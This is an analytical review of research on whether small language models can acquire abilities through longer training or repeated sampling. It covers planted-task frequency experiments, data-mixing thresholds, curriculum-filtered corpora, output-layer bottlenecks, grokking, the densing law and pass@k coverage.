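The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The frequency of planted examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. A run of 50,000 steps contains about ten copies of each training pair at one planted example per batch, and about one copy at the lowest frequency.

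Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed grokking. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes heat maps of the results that show success almost only for larger models at higher frequencies. At the same total frequency, models that saw planted examples in widely separated bursts ended with a higher loss on the comparison task, while short gaps made almost no difference.

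Huang and colleagues also examined how the models internally represented the skills they had learned. In a model that had learned to compare, they found a single direction in its internal representations that stored each token's place in the hidden order. When they replaced the value along that direction with one from another example, the model's answer changed as predicted in 96% of cases. For addition, they looked for the kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in small transformers.

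Models with more of these features also had higher test accuracy, and smaller models developed them more slowly. So there is no sign that the test missed a complete skill in the failing models, which seem not to have developed one.

### Equal loss, unequal skill

If ability depended only on pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues propose, small and large models with the same loss would do equally well on the planted task. Huang and colleagues checked this by plotting loss on the comparison task against loss on general web text.

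With ten to a hundred planted examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. In that range, small models were only slower, as the hypothesis of latent capabilities predicts. With one example per batch, smaller models followed the larger ones at first, then levelled off one by one at different values. Larger models reached a lower task loss at the same general loss and also did better for the same compute.

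This is the best evidence so far that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability on rare material. It doesn't settle whether the small models would have learned later. They stopped improving on the task, but a network learning sparse parity can also appear to make no progress for most of a run before it succeeds. One test, which nobody has run on the OLMo models, is to train a small model ten times longer with one planted example per batch. It would then see as many planted examples as a small model trained for the usual time with ten per batch. The model trained longer should catch up if only the total number matters, but not if frequency matters, as the theory implies.

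### Interference in the gradients

To look for interference directly, Huang and colleagues planted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and examined the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. They worked out which direction of weight change would most improve the comparison task and measured how closely each batch's gradient matched it, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this only for the neurons most involved in the task.

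| Model | Full batch, at steps with planted examples | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | swings widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300 million | 0.04 ± 0.04 | close to 0 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the largest of these models, the planted examples moved the weights slightly but consistently in the right direction for the task, and ordinary text hardly moved them along that direction. In the smallest, ordinary text moved the weights along the task direction so erratically that the planted examples made little visible difference.

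Noise fits the numbers better than erasure does. A positive cosine means that ordinary text pushed the 20-million-parameter model towards the task on average, which should help. Huang and colleagues interpret these matches as random collisions, which is plausible given the large spread.

Width alone may also explain much of the difference in spread, because random directions overlap less in wider models. The 1-billion-parameter model is almost 11 times as wide as the 20-million-parameter one, so for the same number of neurons, chance overlaps should be about 3.3 times smaller (the square root of the width ratio). The measured spread was 4.5 times smaller. This fits the claim that wider models have more room to keep tasks apart, but greater width would reduce the spread for almost any task, whether or not the model had learned it.

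### What the OLMo runs leave open

Huang and colleagues say they did not test larger language models or overtrained ones, used only a few tasks, and chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text. They offer their account alongside two other explanations, that small models can't represent some tasks and that large models learn more from each example.

The caveat about overtraining applies mostly to the larger models. The "20 million" model has 28.8 million parameters in total, so 210 billion tokens gives it about 7,300 tokens per parameter. The smallest model gets about 30,000, the 1-billion-parameter model about 160, and the 4-billion one about 45. The small models therefore failed after a great deal of general training, though they had not seen a great many examples of the rare task.

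Huang and colleagues point out that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. In the two-neuron example, raising the rare task's share from 10% to 17% had the same effect as adding a third neuron.

### Three thousand exposures to each fact

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how longer training affects the learning of facts that appear at a fixed frequency. They mixed invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, into web text. They then trained models with the Pythia design, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted how many of the invented details each model could complete correctly.

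With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then rose quickly to over 60%. With model size fixed, it stayed near zero until biographies made up a certain share of the text. A 70-million-parameter model given 320,000 biographies remembered almost nothing when they were 25% or less of the text, and began to improve steadily above 30%. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them.

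Gu and colleagues then trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, with biographies making up 20% of the training data. After about 3,000 exposures to each biography, its accuracy was still near zero. In the ordinary runs, the same model had begun to learn at higher shares after only a few hundred exposures. The share of biographies in the data mattered more than the number of exposures.

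The model had enough capacity for the biographies, so lack of space can't explain the failure. At 47 bits per person, 320,000 biographies come to about 15 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size could store about nine times as much if it trained on nothing else. Gu and colleagues explain the failure with the same kind of ranking that Huang and colleagues use, in which each unit of capacity goes where it reduces the average loss most. The biographies made up a fifth of the text, but each person accounted for less than a millionth of it, so capacity used for web text reduced the loss more.

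The paper's theory predicts that a model below the threshold never learns the biographies. The measurements are also consistent with the model learning them after extremely long training, since the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew at least exponentially as the share of biographies fell. Whether the model learns them extremely late or never hardly matters for planning a training run.

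The threshold share falls with model size along a power law, which Gu and colleagues confirmed for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia. The power law describes more precisely how frequency can replace size. Small models also crossed the threshold when the researchers discarded some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often, or added short restatements of the facts, which take up less text per exposure. Both methods helped models memorise many more biographies without damaging their general ability.

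Gu and colleagues saw these thresholds for a procedure as well as for facts. They planted examples of calculating the slope between two points. The coordinates were random, so the model had to learn a method that worked for new numbers.

### Early training that gets in the way

The order of the training data may also limit small models. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained image classifiers first on pictures with random labels and then, for much longer, mostly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks remained worse than same-sized networks that started with correct labels, while large networks recovered almost completely.

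The small networks were big enough for the real task and had largely forgotten the random labels by the end, but the early training still hurt their performance. The neurons most active on the old data overlapped heavily with those most active on the new data. This overlap was smaller in larger networks.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. At every size, these models finished with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. This comparison is less convincing, because the models that started with English were also trained on about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng observe that learning had largely settled by the end of each half, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

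The proposed remedy is to replace a random 30% of training steps with English text from the start. At 1 billion parameters, this reduced the final English loss in every combination tested, as well as the average loss over English and the earlier material. Part of that benefit may again come from training on more English. In smaller text-classification experiments, smaller models needed more early exposure.

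If a new training schedule can recover some of a larger model's advantage, part of the smaller model's apparent size limit comes from the training procedure. Strictly speaking, though, abilities recovered this way don't count as learnable with more training.

### A model that stops at fifth grade

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) instead removed material, filtering a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools, from kindergarten to Grade 5 (about age 11).

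A first filter rejected pages with too many words that people usually learn after age 12. Classifiers then estimated the grade level of the remaining pages, and further filters removed algebraic notation and pages with vocabulary typical of higher grades. The process was deliberately strict, and on a test set of school texts it rejected all the material above Grade 5 along with about 65% of the suitable material.

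The filters let through 2.48% of a separate collection of 6,000 passages for older pupils, but only three of the passages they let through contained ideas that were clearly too advanced. A search of the final corpus for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy", found at least one in 0.09% of passages, which is still many passages in a corpus this large.

Li and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this corpus. For each model, they trained a control of the same design on the same number of tokens from unfiltered educational pages. The filtered 5-billion-parameter model says Schrödinger's cat is "a cat with two faces", while the control correctly describes a thought experiment in quantum mechanics.

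The main test was MathCAMPS, a set of generated math questions, each tied to one standard in the American school curriculum. Larger models did much better up to Grade 5 and somewhat better in Grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on elementary arithmetic. In Grade 8, all three filtered models scored close to zero.

Examples in the prompt didn't help with the advanced material either. These are the scores of the filtered 5-billion-parameter model after a round of fine-tuning on elementary material:

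| Prompt | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| With solutions written in sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| With solutions written as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| With answers but no working | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model imitated the examples, giving long or short answers to match, but didn't learn new mathematics from them. Written explanations of the method had no effect.

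Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised scores on elementary questions. Above Grade 5, it helped the filtered model only slightly and the control much more. It made no difference whether the filtered model was trained on elementary questions or on questions from all grades.

But this was a weak way to teach new material. The model practised only on problems that it already solved at least once in 16 attempts, and it never received worked solutions above Grade 5. Practice with rewards didn't create the missing knowledge, but the model might still have learned it from a Grade 8 textbook.

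### How far data sets the ceiling

Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data, not any of these interventions, determined the best performance the models could reach. They also sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem to test whether the models had the missing ability but weren't showing it. The gains slowed after about 100 samples and then practically stopped.

The size of the remaining gap is unclear. With 1,024 attempts each, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the control according to the main text, but about two-thirds as many according to an appendix. Either way, the filtered model sometimes reached a correct Grade 8 answer, whether by reasoning from what it knew or by luck. Repeated sampling helped much more on material within the curriculum, where the chat version of LittleLearner solved 31.4% of elementary problems with one attempt and 78.7%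 with 64.

The control was trained on the relevant text but still did poorly on the advanced questions, so the subject matter of the training text isn't the only limit. In a separate test at 2 billion parameters, splitting numbers into single digits more than doubled the control's score on questions above Grade 5, from 4.6% to 10.3%, and raised the filtered model's from 1.1% to 1.8%.

These experiments don't test training for much longer. Each model was trained on 88 billion tokens, about 140 per parameter for the smallest model and 17 for the largest. More passes over the same corpus would probably not teach the models algebra, since the corpus contains almost none. Whether a model like this can learn an ability with more training depends on what the additional text contains.

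At the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, the filtered model also beat its control on elementary mathematics, which had been left in the training data. This advantage disappeared at larger sizes. Huang and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, because a small model has less capacity to share among competing topics.

The model cards show a similar pattern for text prediction, measured in bits per byte, a form of loss in which lower is better. On elementary-level text, the smallest filtered LittleLearner model scores 0.622, while the control of the same size scores 0.712. The filtered model also beats the LittleLearner control with 5 billion parameters, which is eight times larger and scores 0.644. The filtered model has an advantage on this test because the text resembles everything it was trained on, but that narrower training is also what lets a small model match a large one on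 a narrow task.

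## Learning over time in ordinary language models

The best evidence on abilities that models learn from ordinary text, such as answering history questions or solving maths problems, comes from saved checkpoints. These let researchers compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training.

### Equal loss, equal scores

The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested the models on trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, exam questions and maths word problems, with one English and one Chinese test for each.

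When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, all three models followed the same curve on each test. They found the same pattern in 28 more models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They also read values for Meta's LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, off published graphs. These fit the pattern too, except that early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the graphs caused this.

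On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K (maths word problems) and their Chinese counterparts, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Scores rose early on a reading test with much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the delay on MMLU.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump either. The probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Du and colleagues made these checks only on the exam questions. On GSM8K, where a mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong, compounding errors could still explain part of the jump.

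These experiments include a version of the test needed to assess the latent-capability hypothesis. None of the 28 additional runs, some with 6 billion parameters and some with 500 billion tokens, got clearly above chance on the four hard tests, but the main experiment's 6-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 trillion tokens, did. Even 500 billion tokens is about four times the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size. The model could therefore learn the exam and maths abilities with more training, beyond the point where the usual advice would have been to stop.

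The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer, so it can't be used in the Chinchilla law to calculate which models are too small ever to reach it.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger OLMo models did better at equal loss when a planted task appeared only about once in four million tokens, but not when it was at least ten times as common. Both results can hold if benchmarks mostly test common skills. Reading, eliminating wrong answers and doing simple arithmetic surely come up in ordinary text far more often than once in four million tokens. Many exam facts are rarer, but a benchmark averages over many questions, so a small model could miss more of the rare facts, do slightly better on the common ones and get the same score as a larger model.

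The two studies also cover different ranges of model size: the largest model was 21 times the size of the smallest in Du and colleagues' main experiment, and a thousand times the size of the smallest among the OLMo models. Equal loss might not guarantee equal scores in models well below 300 million parameters, where Du and colleagues had no models. Counting how often training text requires the skills in a benchmark would test this explanation directly, but nobody has done it yet.

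### A shared order of learning

If small models go through the same stages as large ones but more slowly, they should learn skills in the same order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as putting a word in capitals, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were chains of simple tasks, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The team tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models and noted when accuracy on each task first passed 80%. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

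The rank correlation between these orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to letters, then plurals and verb forms, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic and chained tasks mostly near the end. In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both.

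The average of 0.81 probably overstates the agreement. Liu and colleagues put every task that a model never learned into a shared last place, so two models count as agreeing on any task that neither learned. Suppose two models learn the same 45 of 90 tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learns the rest. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.86, because the same 45 tasks tie for last in both rankings. How much this inflates the real average depends on how many tasks the models never learned.

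The agreement also depends on how one defines learning a task. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can quickly reach half of a very poor best score without being able to do the task. That is a good reason, but with a fixed threshold the result partly reflects which tasks are hard for every model.

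We would expect a shared order if small models simply learn later, but a ceiling could also produce one, since a small model might learn the first 40 tasks in the usual order and then stop for good. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the smallest models keep learning new tasks late in training. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters, the ones most likely to have stopped, because they performed poorly. They also had only one run of each model, although onset times vary considerably between Pythia runs with different seeds.

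The same study used the similarity between a model's internal representations of a chained task and of other tasks to predict how accuracy on the chained task would change. Across models, these predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation over training. The method can't forecast whether a small model will learn a task that it always gets wrong, because it builds each representation from prompts that the model answers correctly.

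### Small models that get worse

Some small models lose ability as training continues. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, compared the best and final checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
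| Science questions (SciQ) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Easier science exam questions (ARC-Easy) | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Loss on the training text also rose late in training in models of up to 410 million parameters. The size term of the Chinchilla law doesn't explain this rise, since it only sets a level that loss falls towards. Godey and colleagues fitted a similar law to the larger Pythia models and extrapolated it to the small ones. On average, the small models' final loss was about 8% worse than predicted, and even their best checkpoints were about 4% worse.

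Godey and colleagues blame the softmax bottleneck, a limit in a model's output layer. This layer turns *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, into a score for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

If *d* were 1, the model would have a single dial that raised the scores of some tokens and lowered those of others, in the same proportions whatever the text was about. A model of width 500 has 500 such dials to control 50,000 scores. If the probabilities in real language vary in more than 500 independent ways, the model can't match them all.

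To find out how many independent directions an output layer needs, Godey and colleagues took several finished models, kept everything else fixed and trained new output layers limited to a set number of directions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, whatever the size of the model. In the small Pythia models, whose hidden layers are narrower than 1,000 dimensions, the output layer at first used its directions more and more evenly during training. Then a few directions suddenly came to dominate, at about the time the loss began to rise.

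The trouble may extend beyond the output layer. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) measured how closely each layer's activity at a checkpoint resembled its activity at the end of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fifth of the way through training, the attention layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model averaged 0.7 and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, averaged 0.8. In the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, both kinds averaged about 0.5. Layers that used a smaller share of their available directions also tended to settle later.

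The measure captures only how far a layer is from its final state, so this slow settling doesn't necessarily mean that small models are still learning late in the run. If a model gets worse near the end, its best checkpoint will also look unfinished. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link between settling and the use of directions as purely correlational, and they studied only Pythia.

### Slower learning or a hard limit

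Godey later revised the explanation. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that an output layer of width 2 can give the correct next token the highest probability, to any desired precision, even though a narrow layer can't represent every full set of probabilities. They argue that a narrow layer does more harm during training. The correction for each prediction starts as one number per token in the vocabulary and has to pass back through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, it lost 95% to 99% of its magnitude on the way.

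They then trained eight models with the same 2-billion-parameter design on about 11 billion tokens, varying only the number of independent directions in the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The least restricted model reached the most restricted model's final loss after 700 million tokens, so it learned about 16 times faster. This suggests that narrow models do worse partly because they learn more slowly, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. The runs were too short to show whether the most restricted model would have caught up.

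In another experiment, Godey and Artzi trained a model with 106 million parameters on an artificial language in which every text is one symbol repeated. With the largest vocabulary, about 131,000 symbols, the model failed at every learning rate they tried, even though some setting of its weights would solve the task almost perfectly. They attribute the failure to the output layer. But they kept the training text fixed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol in the largest vocabulary appeared about 300 times, compared with about 40,000 times in the smallest. The rarity of each symbol may explain some of the difficulty, and a longer run might have succeeded.

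A different design can also prevent the late decline. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, the 14-million-parameter OLMo model avoided it. The only design difference from its Pythia counterpart was that its attention and feed-forward layers ran one after the other instead of side by side. In another run of the OLMo model, with fewer tokens and smaller batches, a few directions came to dominate the output layer but the loss didn't rise, so this kind of collapse isn't enough to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained the OLMo models, suspect that Pythia's side-by-side layers contribute to the decline, but they have not confirmed this.

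A small model that avoids the decline may still not catch up. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measures the point where the loss, after falling rapidly early in training, starts to fall much more slowly. All six models below reached this point between about step 3,600 and step 5,200, but the smaller ones had a higher loss when they did. After that, the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of steps. The last two columns use the published exponents to extrapolate.

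| Parameters | Loss at slowdown | Final loss | Fall in loss per doubling of steps | Steps needed to match the next size up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.08 | 3.86 | 1.1% | about 6,000 times as many |
| 37 million | 3.65 | 3.36 | 1.6% | about 40 times |
| 78 million | 3.45 | 3.09 | 2.0% | 7 times |
| 144 million | 3.35 | 2.92 | 2.5% | 4 times |
| 285 million | 3.28 | 2.78 | 2.7% | 2.3 times |
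| 472 million | 3.24 | 2.69 | 3.1% | – |

Rounding in the exponent could change the figure for the smallest model by about a third. The power law also has no floor, so all of these estimates are optimistic. Even so, the model with 285 million parameters looks like it just learns more slowly than the one with 472 million, while the 14-million-parameter model would take so long to catch up that it practically never would.

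### Grokking during pretraining

If grokking occurs in ordinary pretraining, a model could fit its training text long before it could use what it had learned, and the loss would not predict the later improvement. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

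They found no general grokking, in which the model fits most of the training text first and most test scores jump later, but they did report what they call local grokking. They grouped training passages by when the model memorised them, and test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they plotted, which came from mathematics, test accuracy rose sharply well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model memorised later.

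The method makes this result look more dramatic than it is. If researchers pick out the questions that a model began to answer correctly at a certain checkpoint, accuracy on those questions will jump at that checkpoint, even if the model is improving steadily overall. Li and colleagues also focused on passages that the model memorised early, which leaves the most time for a later jump.

"Memorised" may be the wrong word here too, because OLMoE saw most of its text only about once. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has seen that passage, and a model that predicts an unseen passage well has already generalised in some sense.

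Their more interesting evidence comes from inside the model, which began to send different passages through more similar sequences of experts after its loss on those passages had levelled off. As in the small networks that learned parity, the model was still changing in a way that the loss did not show.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used a narrower test with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They found the shortest phrase containing each contrast, and used the model's exposure to such phrases in place of the usual split between training and test examples. They saw delayed generalisation in all five grammatical phenomena they studied. The model's internal representations also became better predictors of whether a sentence was grammatical.

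Neither study reproduces grokking in its original form. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to reproduce it in realistic settings had failed, and that the striking curves often depend on the choice of metric. Du and colleagues suggest a more modest connection, in which a language model underfits its training text as a whole but may already fit particular patterns in it, such as addition. A model could therefore plausibly learn a single skill late without a general change from memorising to understanding. For small models, the more useful experiment would be to keep training one that has failed at a skill.

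### Small models trained on trillions of tokens

Companies have run something like this experiment because small models are cheaper to use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,500 per parameter. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) compares small models for mobile networks, including one with about a billion parameters that was trained on 28 trillion tokens.

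Small models can beat much larger ones from a few years earlier. Du and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, despite using less training compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model of LLaMA's size would need 5.7 trillion training tokens to match GPT-3's loss. The LLaMA models were trained on at most 1.4 trillion, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the result. Du and colleagues also credit better data filtering.

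Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure this progress across many models. They trained small reference models and used them to estimate each model's effective size, which is the number of parameters that a model built like the reference models and trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match its benchmark score. A model's density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

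Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from four months earlier. The 2025 journal version covers 51 models. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

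The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Effective sizes in the tens of billions of parameters are extrapolations, because the largest reference model had only 0.8 billion. The trend also follows the best model at each date, and the best of many releases tends to score higher than the best of a few.

#### How much comes from longer training

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, without separating the two. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the effect of more data. By that law, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches a model 2.2 times larger trained on 1 trillion. Unlimited data would raise that factor only to about 4.

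Measured density rose much more than that, increasing more than thirtyfold from below 0.1 for the first LLaMA models to about 3 for a 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model. The early LLaMA models were trained on roughly as many tokens as the reference models, so short training can't explain their low density. Longer training therefore seems to explain only a small part of the increase. The estimate is crude, because density comes from benchmark scores while the Chinchilla law describes loss on general text, but the difference is large.

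Better data is probably a major part of the rest. Its effect is hard to isolate in commercial models because developers usually change the amount and quality of data together. The Index model, for instance, got most of its curated data in the last phase of its long run. Strictly speaking, an improvement from such a run doesn't count as learnable with more training.

Some of the increase may not reflect general ability. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, before any instruction tuning, to avoid rewarding practice on similar questions. But they warn that many developers now mix question-and-answer material into pretraining, and that some models are over-optimised for well-known benchmarks. Questions written after a model's release would give a fairer comparison.

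Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, is another possible source. Of the distilled or pruned models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model it came from. Distillation may still have helped, because a small model can be less dense than its teacher and still be much better than it would have been with ordinary training.

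#### Skills and facts

Small models appear to have caught up much less on facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses about 1,300 questions on increasingly obscure facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. If the densing law applied to these facts, scores at a given size should have risen by 0.0129 per month, but the measured rise was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

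Even at the upper end of the margin of error, density for facts would double only about every 14 months. When choosing questions, the study dropped any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This favours larger models and so exaggerates the link with size, but it doesn't obviously hide improvement over time among models of the same size.

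## More inference compute for small models

Under this hypothesis, even a small model whose training is over may already be able to do a task it appears to fail, and need only more computation when it answers. It can use that computation for many separate attempts or for longer reasoning within one attempt, and the two approaches have very different effects.

### Ten thousand attempts

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they have computed, so repeated attempts at the same question give different answers. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on every attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 – p)^k, so for that problem

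pass@k = 1 – (1 – p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 – C(n – c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@2 is 1 – 21/45, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

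The argument that sampling reveals hidden ability in small models goes back to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew 10,000 answers per problem from models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The problems included 128 from MATH, a collection of maths questions, and others from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems.

| Model | Test | One attempt | 10,000 attempts |
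|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes up to 12 billion | CodeContests | 0% | 0% |

Anyone who saw only the single attempts would conclude that the 160-million-parameter model can't do these maths problems at all.

Brown and colleagues also found that, within each model family, the coverage curves of large and small models had about the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differed mainly in position. Raising coverage from one given level to another took about the same multiplicative increase in attempts for every model in the family. We would expect this if small models had the same abilities as large ones but succeeded less often per attempt.

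Small models can also make better use of a fixed amount of inference compute. With the same compute, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters always solved more problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, grade-school maths and formal proofs. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

The 57% figure is much lower than it would be if the model had the same 0.27% chance of solving every MATH problem. In that case, it would solve 93% of them within 1,000 attempts, and after 10,000, its chance of still failing on any given problem would be about one in 500 billion.

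The model's average success rate was 0.27%, but the problems varied very widely in difficulty. It never solved about 55 of the 128 problems in 10,000 attempts at each. A problem with a success rate of 0.03% would go unsolved in that many attempts only 5% of the time, so most of the 55 must have been harder than that.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how this spread affects the gains from repeated attempts. The chance that every attempt at a single problem fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average improvement across a test usually follows a much slower power law. They confirmed both patterns in the Pythia results on MATH.

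A hypothetical test with four equal-sized groups of problems shows how the two fit together. The success rate per attempt is 10% in the easiest group and 0.01% in the hardest.

| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

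Each group of problems goes from mostly unsolved to almost completely solved over a fairly narrow range of inference compute. But the groups make this shift one after another, so the overall score rises by about 25 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved an exact version for large numbers of attempts:

–log(pass@k) ≈ a / k^b

This holds if and only if the density of problems with a very small success rate p is proportional to p^(b – 1). A small b means that many problems are close to impossible. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the left-hand side. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of problems left unsolved.

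The exponent is usually below 1. The average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is then infinite, because a few problems take so many. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) therefore concluded in *More Bang for the Buck* that someone with a fixed budget and many problems should move on after every failure and come back later. They proved that no other way of dividing up independent attempts solves more problems.

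The power law can't show whether the model would solve the remaining problems with more attempts. After 10,000 failures, a success rate of one in 50,000 looks almost the same as one in a trillion. To forecast coverage at larger k, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution that continues below the smallest rate they could measure. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it assumes that the model would solve some of these problems given enough attempts.

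### When a rare correct answer counts as an ability

Solving a problem after many attempts doesn't by itself show that a model has the ability to solve it, just as opening a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations doesn't show that someone knew the right one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model which gives every text some probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. If unlimited attempts were allowed, even a program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would count as having every ability, though it would produce any given ten-token answer only about once in 10^47 attempts.

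*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this more precise by defining Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ per attempt. It shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The mean τ under these weights is 1/(k + 1), so pass@10,000 mostly reflects whether the success rate is above roughly one in 10,000, a very low bar for most purposes.

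The easier an answer is to guess, the more likely a model is to get it right by chance over many attempts. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for reasoning models, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Picking numbers at random would solve 6% of the questions within 64 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and practically all of them within 10,000.

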